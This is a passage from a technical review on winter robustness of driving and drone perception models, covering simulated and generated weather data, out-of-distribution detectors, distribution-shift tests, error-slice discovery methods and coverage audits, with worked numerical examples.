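Simulators let researchers change the weather while keeping the traffic the same. The best-known example in this field is *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022), a driving dataset built with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It has 2.5 million labelled frames from 4,850 sequences. The weather and light stay fixed in 4,250 sequences and change gradually in the other 600, for example from clear to foggy and back.

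SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset made with the CARLA simulator, varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the density of traffic and pedestrians. It has no snow, which CARLA doesn't natively include. It can still help answer two questions that matter for winter: whether a model adapts better to gradual change than to sudden change, and whether performance drops in simulation match those on real roads.

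Sun and colleagues trained a segmentation network on clear daytime images, where it scored 83.6 mIoU. They then used unlabelled images to adapt it to a new condition, either directly or through intermediate conditions such as dusk.

| New condition | No adaptation | One jump | In steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 61.0 | 64.9 |
| Fog | 62.4 | 59.1 | 57.3 |

Adapting the network in steps worked better for night and rain. In fog, adaptation made the network worse, and adapting in steps made it worse still. Gradual adaptation seems to amplify the adaptation method's effect, whether good or bad, so a team would need some labelled images from the new condition to check that adaptation was helping.

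Sun and colleagues also tried adjusting the network on every incoming frame. This worked best when they had few sequences for adaptation, but it reduced the network's accuracy in the original conditions, and that accuracy did not recover when the sequence returned to those conditions. A car that adapted to a snow squall this way might afterward perceive its surroundings less accurately in clear weather than it did before.

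### Whether simulated losses match real ones

Sun and colleagues trained the same methods on simulated data from SHIFT and real data from BDD100K, then tested each trained model on other conditions from the same dataset. The methods ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their performance dropped in broadly similar patterns. The researchers conclude that findings from SHIFT hold on real data.

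Their own calibration results only partly support this. They measured the segmentation network's expected calibration error, in percentage points:

| Condition | SHIFT | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| Rain | 64.3 | 7.7 |
| Night | 64.7 | 48.6 |

Performance dropped at night in both datasets. Rain and fog reduced it severely in simulation but made almost no difference on real images. BDD100K has very few foggy images, so its fog figure is uncertain, but rain is common enough in the dataset that the mismatch for rain is harder to dismiss.

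Object detection shows a similar mismatch in fog. On SHIFT's simulated images, Faster R-CNN lost 55% of its clear-weather score in fog, 12% in rain and 67% at night. In the test by Mahin and colleagues on real Swiss images, the same type of detector lost 0% in fog, 19% in rain and 50% at night. The tests differ in overlap threshold and fog density, and the Swiss test also involved a change of country. Still, a team that set its priorities from the simulation would have put fog well ahead of rain, while the real images suggest putting rain first.

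### Drones in simulated snow

Lenhard and colleagues simulated snow for cameras that detect drones in urban airspace. They took 15 sequences from SynDroneVision, an existing virtual dataset, and rendered them again in different seasons and weather. The resulting dataset, SynDroneVision-Weather (SDV-W), has 55,187 images, including 6,000 with falling snow. Each drone keeps its original position and path.

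They then tested seven YOLO detectors trained on the original virtual images and some real ones, but on no simulated bad weather. The table gives the average change from the matching clear image, in percentage points. A box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.25, which is a lenient threshold.

| Condition | Change in mAP | Change in share of drones missed |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | −8.1 | +15.8 |
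| Fog | −6.2 | +12.7 |

Snow caused about 158 extra misses per 1,000 drones but barely changed the share of detections that were false alarms, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the problem. Under a stricter overlap requirement, snow lowered mAP by 12.2 points because the boxes also became less accurate. Falling leaves, by contrast, added false alarms but barely changed mAP.

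The snow figure reflects the change of season as well as falling snow, because the snowy images show bare or snow-covered trees in winter light, while their clear partners show spring or summer. SDV-W also includes 2,600 clear winter images, and comparing the snowy images with these would separate the effect of snowfall from that of the season.

### Training on simulated weather

Lenhard and colleagues next added SDV-W to the training data and tested the detectors on real footage. The benefit varied by dataset:

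- On LRDDv1, a long-range dataset with summer and winter footage, mAP at an overlap of 0.5 rose by 10.4 to 14.1 points, although the detectors missed about as many drones as before.
- On LRDDv2, another long-range dataset, the average mAP hardly changed, but false alarms fell for all seven detectors.
- On DUT Anti-UAV, a general dataset, the share of missed drones fell by an average of 4.4 points, but false alarms rose for six of the seven detectors.

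The abstract credits SDV-W with reducing both misses and false alarms, but the DUT Anti-UAV results show a trade-off between them.

The real footage contains almost no visible snowfall or fog. Lenhard and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly in clear and overcast weather, so these gains don't show that simulated snow helps in real snow. Adding SDV-W also made the dataset 37% larger, and the extra images may have helped whatever weather they showed.

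To check this, the researchers used a different detector, YOLO-FEDER FusionNet, and replaced some of the original virtual images with SDV-W images, keeping the total constant. This brought no consistent benefit on the public datasets but helped on some of the team's own recordings. At one site, it raised summer mAP from 74.3 to an average of 78.7, close to the 79.4 reached when the SDV-W images were added without removing any originals. Variety therefore explains some of the gain at that site, but the experiment doesn't explain the much larger gain on LRDDv1 for the seven YOLO detectors.

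The team's recordings also show little evidence of a benefit specific to winter. At the first site, adding SDV-W raised mAP by 5.1 points in summer and 0.9 in winter. At a second site, winter mAP fell by 7.4 points even though false alarms almost disappeared. The drop came mainly from less accurate bounding boxes around small drones.

### Generated images

Image generators learn what a condition looks like from examples. CycleGAN, a 2017 method, trains one network to turn day images into night images and another to do the reverse, without needing matched pairs of the same scene. It also trains two networks to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realism. Converting an image and then converting it back must reproduce the original, which makes the generators less likely to move or delete objects.

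Xu used CycleGAN to add artificial night images to a detector's BDD100K training data. The real day and night images always totalled 40,000. Xu measured AP50, averaged over classes, on real night images.

| Real night images in training | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 2.1 |
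| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 0.2 |

The gain was largest without real night images and almost disappeared once half the set was real. The first row lists zero real night images, but CycleGAN itself had been trained on 4,386 of them. A team with that many could label them instead, and 5,000 labelled night images raised the score by 10.1 points.

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, can already depict snow because they have trained on huge collections of web images. Mortimer and Maehlisch (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics*, use one to add settled snow to the ground in photographs. They select the ground using the existing labels, which leaves the rest of the photograph intact and lets them relabel the changed area as snow. The model sometimes added unrequested people, animals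 and bushes, so a second model checks each image and discards those with invented obstacles. The paper presents a concept and doesn't measure whether the images improve a detector.

Generated images can also make a detector worse. In *t-RAIN*, Marathe and Prabhu report that a Faster R-CNN detector's mAP on real bad-weather photographs fell from 48.6 to 30.8 after fine-tuning on bad-weather scenes generated by DALL-E 2. Much of the drop came from motorcycles and bicycles, which were missing from the generated set and whose scores fell to zero. But the score for people also fell, from 70.3 to 54.3. Marathe and Prabhu note that the generated people looked unnatural, which they attribute to the generator's privacy safeguards. Mixing in real photographs during fine-tuning might have prevented some of this loss.

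World models generate driving video that researchers can steer with text and driving actions. GAIA-1 and DriveDreamer, both from 2023, are early examples. Such a model could in principle show a car sliding through a stop sign, which a filter cannot add. But it has no explicit physics of snow, so a convincing video could still show the wrong stopping distance or a pedestrian who vanishes behind a flurry.

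### A test against real bad-weather images

Shapiro and colleagues ran one of the more informative tests of generated driving data, because they compared it with simple filters and real bad weather. They rendered matching scenes in CARLA, made some of them more realistic with diffusion models, and trained another network to convert real clear photographs to adverse conditions. They then fine-tuned a segmentation model on different training sets, all of which included ACDC's clear images, and tested it on ACDC.

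| Added to the clear images | mIoU in snow | mIoU at night | mIoU on clear images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.97 | 57.81 | 78.57 |
| Filtered images | 77.79 | 60.61 | 78.20 |
| Generated and filtered images | 77.85 | 60.48 | 81.72 |
| Real bad-weather images | 82.54 | 62.12 | 78.82 |

Real bad-weather images improved the snow score by 5.57 points. Filters achieved 15% of that gain and the full generated set achieved 16%, a difference of 0.06 points. The CARLA simulator has no snow, so the snowy images had to come from filters and diffusion models, which may partly explain the small difference.

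The clear-only baseline was fair and stricter than usual, because it had already learned ACDC's Swiss streets and cameras. A model trained only on Cityscapes could improve just by learning those. Shapiro and colleagues also repeated each segmentation experiment ten times. Their headline gain of 1.39 points is less convincing evidence about bad weather, because it includes the large improvement on clear images. On bad-weather images alone, the score rose from 75.1 to 75.5.

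Two details could have favoured the generated data. The team chose the components of its method using detection scores on the same ACDC validation images, and it matched the colours of some generated images to 20 real unlabelled frames from each kind of weather. But the real bad-weather images also added new street scenes and objects, which converted photographs could not.

### When synthetic data helps

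Synthetic data is most useful before the first real snow. A team launching in a northern city in September has no local snow recordings, so even a gain of one or two points is worth the small effort. Simulation can also expose gross failures early, such as a LiDAR detector that reports a wall in heavy snowfall. Xu's results suggest that the benefit will shrink as the team collects real recordings.

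Simulation has a more lasting use in reproducing rare and dangerous events. A team can't safely stage a child running out from behind a snowbank, and recording such an event by chance could take years. A simulator can repeat the scene with different speeds, clothing and snowfall. Companies such as Waymo use simulation alongside road driving. Engineers can also increase the simulated snowfall until the detector fails, then look for real recordings with similar snowfall.

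### The case against relying on it

A detector trained on simulated snow can learn features specific to the simulated snow. If the simulated flakes all have the same soft edge, the detector may learn to ignore soft-edged specks and still fail on real flakes. Testing on images from the same simulator would miss this problem, just as a summer validation set misses a winter failure. Only real snowy images can reveal it, so a team that uses simulation still needs to collect some.

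Large pretrained models can now do some of the labelling of real bad-weather footage, which also weakens the case for synthetic data, since it became attractive largely because that labelling takes so long. Gohari and colleagues used SAM3 to label their bad-weather recordings automatically, then trained the much smaller YOLOv8 on those labels and report a substantial improvement in its accuracy. The labels include SAM3's mistakes, such as any pedestrians it misses in snow, so people still need to check a sample. But because the footage is real, it includes effects of snow that nobody thought to simulate.

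## Tests of methods for finding a missing condition

The recording dates are enough to show that a summer dataset lacks snow. Other gaps, such as low sun on wet asphalt or wildfire smoke at dusk, are harder to spot. Researchers have developed automatic methods that score how unfamiliar each image is, test whether a stream of images has changed, or search a model's errors for a common cause.

### Scoring a single image

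An out-of-distribution detector scores how unlike the training data an input is and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest kind uses the perception model's own confidence. A classifier produces a number z for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The confidence score is the largest of them:

confidence = largest value of e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), over all classes k

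If the numbers for car, pedestrian and background are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. If snow obscures the object and the numbers become 2, 1.5 and 1, the confidence falls to 0.51, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 flags the image. But if a snowbank produces 5, 1 and 0, the model classifies it as a car with a confidence of 0.98, and the detector does not flag it. Like calibration error, the score does not reveal a pedestrian that the model failed to detect.

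Feature-based detectors don't depend on the perception model. They run each image through a separate pretrained network, which turns it into a vector f of several hundred numbers or more, and compare f with the vectors of the training images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested several such comparisons. The cheapest uses the average training vector, f̄, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two:

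similarity = f · f̄ / (|f| × |f̄|)

Suppose each vector has two numbers and f̄ is (0.8, 0.6). A new clear image at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to f̄, and a snowy one at (−0.28, 0.96) has 0.35.

The average works poorly if the training images form separate clusters, such as open streets and tunnels, because an image halfway between the clusters is close to the average but resembles neither. Keser and colleagues therefore also estimated how densely the training images fill each region of the feature space and flagged images from sparse regions. Their best detector estimated the density with a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the training vectors into a bell-shaped cloud whose density is easy to calculate.

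### Weather compared with new objects

Keser and colleagues set each detector to pass 95% of familiar images, then measured what share of unfamiliar images it also passed. In the tests on real weather, the familiar images included ACDC's clear-weather scenes, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising Swiss streets or ACDC's camera. The tests on new objects used real road hazards in conditions like those in Cityscapes. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images passed by a normalising flow on features from four pretrained networks; lower is better.

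| Features from | New objects | Snow | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37% | 3% | 4% | 22% | 23% |
| Grounding DINO | 16% | 4% | 8% | 35% | 2% |
| DINO | 59% | 34% | 35% | 58% | 27% |
| DINOv2 | 46% | 28% | 46% | 58% | 31% |

All four detectors found snow more easily than new objects, probably because snow changes the whole image while a new object covers only a small part of it. Rain was harder to detect, since a wet street can look much like a dry one.

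The choice of features mattered a great deal. DINOv2 helps segmentation models work in snow, but it was much worse than CLIP at revealing snow. This may be because its features change little with the weather, as *The Constant Eye* found for its successor, DINOv3. That stability would help a perception model work in snow but make the snow harder to detect.

Mild weather is also harder to detect. The Grounding DINO detector passed 36% of images with light simulated fog and none with thick fog.

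Scores based on the perception model's own outputs did much worse. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In thick simulated fog, the entropy of a segmentation network's outputs had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 1.00 for the Grounding DINO detector.

A detector can rate bad weather as more normal than clear weather. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports two sets of results for the CovariateFlow detector on small photographs with simulated weather. In one set, the average AUROC was 0.74 for snow but 0.19 for fog, and it fell to 0.07 in the thickest fog. In the other, the average was 0.36 for snow and 0.72 for fog. A team that tested such a detector only on snow could badly misjudge how well it detects fog.

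Detectors also raise false alarms. One that passes 95% of familiar images flags the other 5%, which at ten frames per second is a false alarm every two seconds on average. If a team used the CLIP detector to search for snow in 100,000 frames, 1,000 of them snowy, it would flag 970 snowy frames and 4,950 others, so only about one flagged frame in six would contain snow. That may be acceptable for a team choosing frames to inspect, but a car would have to wait until most frames over several seconds were flagged before it reacted.

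### Every snowflake or none

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift, in which new kinds of object appear. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system trained to recognise cars.

Many detectors designed to find new kinds of object often react to changes in appearance instead. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), modern detectors were better at flagging paintings and other renditions of familiar objects than photographs of new ones, even when both were similarly far from the training images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added images of familiar objects in changed conditions to the test, which detectors were supposed to accept as normal. Most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 10% because they tended to flag these images too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that detectors do best when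 the objects are very different and the conditions nearly the same.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that flagging familiar objects in new conditions contradicts the aim of building models that generalise. By that standard, a detector should not flag a street just because it is snowy, so it would give no warning if the perception model failed there.

Suppose a perception model handles 80 of 100 snowy frames well and makes a serious error in the other 20. An alarm that reacts to snow flags about 97 frames, about 78 of them harmless. An alarm that ignores the weather flags about 5 frames and misses about 19 of the 20 errors. Neither alarm can separate the 20 bad frames, which are the ones the car needs flagged, from the other 80.

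Unfamiliarity is somewhat related to error. Keser and colleagues tested a Cityscapes-trained segmentation network on images from India. It scored 43.6 mIoU on all the images, 46.9 on the most familiar half and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. Discarding three-quarters of the images therefore raised the score by only 5.8 points, and a moving car can't discard most of what its cameras record.

The right method depends on the system's operational design domain. If the domain excludes snow, the detector should flag every snowy frame, and a simple detector may be enough. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports near-perfect detection of changed conditions with a simple model of low-level image statistics. Such a detector would raise constant alarms in a service that runs all winter, so that service needs another way to find out when its perception model is wrong.

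### Testing a stream of images

Instead of judging one frame, a team can test whether last week's frames as a whole differ from the validation frames. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such two-sample tests. The best one overall uses the outputs of the classifier that the team already has:

1. Run the classifier on the validation images and on the new images, and record the probability it gives each class.
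2. For each class, work out what share of the probabilities falls below each possible value, separately for the old and new images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, Z, is the largest difference between the two shares.
3. Convert each Z to a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed.
4. Report a change if the smallest p-value is below α / K, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms and K is the number of classes.

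Dividing by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, is necessary because ten tests have ten chances of finding a difference by luck.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the team compares 100 validation images with 100 new ones. The probability for "pedestrian" is below 0.5 in 20% of the validation images and 46% of the new ones, and this is the largest difference, so Z is 0.26. With α at 5%, the significance level for each class is 0.5%. Samples of this size need a Z of about 0.245 to reach that level, so the test reports a change. With 1,000 images on each side, a Z of 0.08 would be enough.

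Rabanser and colleagues tried this test on handwritten digits and small photographs that they had altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. The table shows how often the test detected these changes.

| Share of new images altered | 50 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 52% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 61% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

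A week of continuous snow would be much easier to detect than a few snowy frames scattered through a month. For rare changes, Rabanser and colleagues suggest scoring individual images instead.

The test also assumes independent images, but consecutive driving frames are correlated. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, 1,000 frames from one drive with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 10 independent frames. This raises the required Z from 0.08 to about 0.8. A team that ignored the correlation would find a "change" between almost any two streets. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlated data as an open problem, but a team can reduce the error by taking one frame from each of many drives.

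A change may also not show in the outputs. If snow made a detector miss some cars and mistake an equal number of snowbanks for cars, with similar confidence, its outputs could look the same as before. The test should at least include the number of objects found, since simulated snow mainly made the drone detectors miss drones.

### When a detected change does no harm

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data differ, so it can detect a shift that does not make the model less accurate. In one experiment in *Failing Loudly*, a classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and then given photographs of the same objects taken from the opposite side. The two-sample test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before.

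Rabanser and colleagues found a difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did no noticeable harm, but with enough data, a test can detect differences that are too small to matter. In driving, a new windscreen or a change of route could also produce a detectable but harmless difference.

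To check whether a change in the data has harmed a model's accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images held back from its training, the data have changed. They then have someone label the images it most confidently identifies as new, and measure the original model's accuracy on those. This took 10 to 100 labels for every 10,000 images. But the second classifier detected only 21% of changes when it had 100 new images, compared with 67% when it had 10,000.

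### Estimating accuracy without labels

The estimator by Garg and colleagues, described earlier, needs no labels for the new images. It estimates accuracy as the share of those images on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on the validation images.

The size of its error follows from this definition:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share confident but wrong − share unsure but right

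The threshold makes these two shares equal on the validation images, so they cancel out. The estimate stays correct in snow only if the two shares remain equal there. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 93% | 55% |
| Confident but wrong | 2% | 15% |
| Unsure but right | 2% | 5% |
| Unsure and wrong | 3% | 25% |
| Estimated accuracy | 95% | 70% |
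| True accuracy | 95% | 60% |

The estimator correctly shows a large drop in accuracy in snow, but it overstates the accuracy by 10 points because confident errors have become more common than correct predictions made with low confidence. Calculating the two shares requires labels, so without them the team can't tell how far off the estimate is. In object detection, the estimate also leaves out objects that the model missed, because they have no confidence value.

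A team can still use such an estimate to decide which week's recordings to label first.

### How Domino groups errors

A team that knows its model does worse on some images still needs to find out what those images have in common. Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar examples with unusually many errors. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with three steps.

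Domino uses CLIP to embed each validation image as a vector. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy street lies close to the words "snowy street".

**Slice.** Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical image vectors, correct labels and model predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the data most probable, where the probability of an image is the sum over all groups j of

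P(group j) × P(vector | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

If γ is zero, the groups depend only on how the images look. A higher γ favours groups whose images share the same kind of error, such as a missed stop sign.

To describe a group, Domino averages its vectors and subtracts the average vector for the group's most common class. For a group of missed stop signs in snow, this removes what all stop signs share and should leave mainly the snow. Domino then chooses the phrase whose vector best matches the remainder.

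Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes a test of the Domino method on an ordinary image classifier. Domino found that the classifier had trouble recognising racing cars and cars photographed from the inside. Whether these errors matter depends on the use, since a driverless car rarely needs to recognise the inside of another vehicle.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had created, in each of which a model did badly on a known group of inputs. The cases covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked description of the group was correct in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly.

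Domino worked better with CLIP's vectors than with the tested model's internal features, which lowered its score on photographs by nearly 15 points. A model that never learned to represent snow may have no feature that groups snowy images together, so an outside network's features are better for finding them.

### SliceLens and HiBug2

Newer methods start from a description and then look for images that match it. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and also generates suggestions from captions of the images. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then scores how well each object fits each suggestion. The score is e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no)), where "yes" and "no" are the numbers the model assigns to the two answers.

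SliceLens accepts a condition as a cause of errors only if the error rate rises as images match the condition more closely. "Bicycle obscured by a person" passed this test, but "bicycle at night" failed because the images that matched it most closely had lower error rates.

Zhang and colleagues tested SliceLens on photographs in which experts had identified 21 kinds of detection error. Its precision at 10, the share of its ten best matches that belonged to the expert's group, was 0.73, compared with 0.31 for the best earlier method tested. A later version of the paper, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), renames the method and adds a stronger competitor, HiBug2, which scored 0.63, reducing the lead from 0.42 to 0.10.

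The task was also easier than a real search because the researchers replaced the model's other errors with correct answers, which left only the errors in the expert groups to find. The only driving images came from KITTI, which has no bad weather.

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use GPT to list attributes, such as visibility or background clutter, and tag every image accordingly. A program then searches combinations of tags, drops those with fewer than ten images, and reports the ones where the model scores at least 0.2 below its average.

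HiBug2 found 2,014 to 4,808 such groups for each of four detectors on KITTI's cars and pedestrians. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, so switching to another detector would probably not have fixed the worst problems.

Some groups on such a long list will be there by chance. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a group of ten randomly chosen images has a 12% chance of scoring 60% or lower. A search for such scores among 10,000 unrelated groups of that size would therefore report about 1,200 by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare the results with the expert groups. By this measure, 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 groups were relevant, compared with 74% of the 102 from their own method.

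Still, the groups can help a team choose data. When Chen and colleagues added 500 images from HiBug2's worst groups to a detector's training data, its mAP rose from 65.1 to 68.3. Adding 500 randomly chosen images instead raised it to 65.5.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Someone has to interpret these groups before acting on them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses the motivating example of an engineer who concludes that a car's software misses stop signs in snow. The company might then send cars to snowy regions to collect more data, or delay the launch there. If the engineer is wrong, the company is working on the wrong problem.

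Johnson and colleagues tested how often such conclusions are right. They gave groups of everyday photographs, containing objects such as trains or broccoli, to 15 computer science students and showed them which of these objects a model had missed. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class.

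| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. This can happen because the methods select errors. A group might contain 20 stop signs in snow that the model missed and none that it found, even though the model finds most stop signs in snow.

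The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from the two methods, while each gave a different explanation for 30%. An engineer who suspects that snow is the missing condition should therefore measure the model's accuracy on a new sample of snowy images before sending out a recording team.

### Conditions with no examples

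Slice discovery can't find a failure in snow if the validation data contain no snow. HiBug2 produced thousands of error groups for KITTI, but none could involve snow because KITTI has no snow images. Slice discovery assumes that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, as Eyuboglu and colleagues state formally, and a missing condition breaks that assumption.

Very rare conditions are nearly as hard to find as missing ones. The "rare" groups in Domino's tests made up between 1% and 10% of their class, while fog appears in only 13 of BDD100K's validation images, or 0.13%. Those 13 images are just enough for HiBug2 to form a group. If it split them into seven daytime and six nighttime images, it would drop both groups for being too small.

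A language model can suggest a condition that the data lack. In *GH-ESD*, suggestions drawn from general knowledge had a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn from image captions. But the method still needs images to test the suggestions. The test for cars heavily hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few examples.

HiBug2 also predicts failures outside the validation set, either by swapping one tag in a known error group for a similar one or by asking GPT directly. For object detection, performance was 64.6% lower on groups predicted by the first method and 18.0% lower on those predicted by the second, though the paper's introduction attributes the larger figure to classification. Chen and colleagues could calculate these drops only because they had images of the predicted groups. For a team without snowy images, a predicted failure in snow is a reason to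 record some.

### Coverage audits

Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap within an operational design domain. Either the training data are insufficient or wrong, or the data are adequate but the model has failed to learn from them, perhaps because of poor training settings. Slice discovery suits the second kind. A team has to find the first kind by comparing its data with the conditions it expects in deployment, without relying on the model's errors.

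The starting point is a written list of operating conditions and their combinations, since a dataset with plenty of snow and plenty of darkness may still have no snow at night. Six kinds of weather, five road surfaces and four kinds of light make 120 three-way combinations, so a team can start with the 74 pairs and add larger combinations where it has reason to expect problems.

Weather records can supply the condition for each recording. Frames normally have a time and a GPS position, so a program can look up the snowfall, snow depth and visibility at the nearest weather station and calculate the height of the sun. The records also cover days when nobody was recording, so they can be used to estimate how often each condition will occur in service. They are less reliable for a particular street. A station at an airport may report snow that never reached the city centre, and the snow depth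 in a field is a poor guide to the depth on a ploughed road.

Text search can find conditions that weather stations don't record, such as a caked lens or a snowbank across a pavement. It can also be used on the unlabelled images that a company's cars collect in service, which may already include the missing condition. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an interactive system for examining object detectors that supports text queries.

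Johnson and colleagues checked the students' descriptions with a simple text search. They ranked images by how closely their CLIP vectors matched the text's, then looked through the top results and kept up to 40 that fitted. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they found fewer than 15 matches. Few results can mean either that the condition is missing or that the search failed. Adding known examples to the collection helps an engineer tell which, because a working search should rank them near the top.

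### A worked audit of a summer-only dataset

Suppose a team has 1.2 million labelled frames from a northern city, recorded on 80 days between May and September, and plans to run a service there all year. It lists the conditions it expects, then uses ten years of weather records to estimate how often each will occur. The conditions overlap, so the frequencies don't add up to 100%.

| Condition | Expected share of service hours | Recording days | Result |
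|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 35% | 20 | Covered |
| Rain | 8% | 14 | Covered |
| Low sun | 12% | 4 | Weak |
| Fog | 1% | 1 | Weak |
| Falling snow | 6% | 0 | Missing |
| Snow on the ground | 25% | 0 | Missing |
| Snow on the ground, in darkness | 11% | 0 | Missing |

The table counts days because frames from the same day are not independent. It also shows that a team considering only snowstorms would miss most of the problem, because snow lies on the ground for about four times as many hours as it falls.

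To check the weather records, the team adds 50 snowy images from a public dataset to its frames and searches for "a street covered in snow". The top 200 results include 46 of the added images, and the other 154 show white vans, pale concrete and fallen blossom. The search can evidently find snow, and the team's own frames contain little or none. The added images may have been easier to find because they come from a different camera, so the team also looks through a random sample of its own frames.

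Next, the team runs a slice discovery method on its validation set. The team finds that the model misses cyclists in low sun, and confirms the problem on a fresh sample of such images. The results include nothing about snow, and the team rightly doesn't take this as evidence that the model works in snow.

The team must now either record data in snow before offering a winter service, or exclude snow from the operational design domain and stop the cars when it appears. For now, the team excludes snow. It tests a feature-based detector on public images of snow and fog, then installs it as an alarm.

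In October, a two-sample test on one frame from each of several hundred drives detects a change. The most unfamiliar frames show bare trees and leaves on the road. Annotators label 200 objects in these frames. The model missed 12 of them (6%), compared with 5% in the summer validation set, so the team keeps the service running.

The test detects another change in November, after safety drivers have recorded the first snow on several days. This time the model missed 54 of 200 objects (27%). The 200 objects come from the most unfamiliar frames, so the miss rate across all snowy driving may be lower. The team labels a random sample of the snowy frames to measure that rate, and meanwhile keeps snow outside the operational design domain.

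## Experiments on what new data to collect, and how much

Once a team knows that its training data lack snow, it has to decide which snowy frames to label and how many. Most experiments on such targeted collection used everyday photographs, book reviews or medical records, so their methods apply to winter driving better than their numerical results do.

### How a group's error falls with more data

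Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error on one group of examples as a sum of three terms:

group error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number from all groups. Only the group's own data can reduce the first term, while data from any group can reduce the second. Collecting more data does not lower the floor, δ. The other symbols set the size of the first two terms and how fast they shrink.

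Suppose a detector trained on 1,000 snowy frames and 99,000 clear ones has a snow error of 20%. The first term contributes 10 points, the second 5 and the floor 5, and both exponents are 0.5. Adding 1,000 snowy frames would cut the error to 17.0%, while adding 100,000 clear frames would cut it only to 18.5%.

Rolf and colleagues fitted this formula to five datasets, each split into two groups. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, p was about 0.5, and data from one group made almost no difference to the results for the other. For book reviews, the total amount of data mattered more. For photographs of skin lesions, data from older patients improved the results for younger ones, but not the other way round.

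The exponent strongly affects how many examples are needed. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples from the group when the exponent is 0.5, and 32 times as many when it is 0.2, the value for older patients' skin photographs.

The formula also gives the mix that minimises average error for a fixed amount of training data. Each group's best share is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is how common the group is in deployment. If snow makes up 4% of a year's driving, p is 0.5 and σ is the same for snow and clear weather, snow should make up 11% of the training data. If σ² is four times as large for snow, its share should be 23%. Even a team that cares only about its average error over the year should therefore usually collect a larger share of snow data than its cars will encounter.

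### A budget that depends on the floor

In a hypothetical pilot, a team trains a detector with 500 labelled snowy frames and measures a 24% error in snow. With 2,000 frames, the error is 17%. The team wants to reach 12%.

If the error follows a power law with no floor, it equals c × n^(−p), where n is the number of frames. The error fell from 24% at 500 frames to 17% at 2,000, so p is log(24/17) / log 4, or about 0.249. Reaching 12% would then take 2,000 × (17/12)^(1/0.249), or about 8,100 frames.

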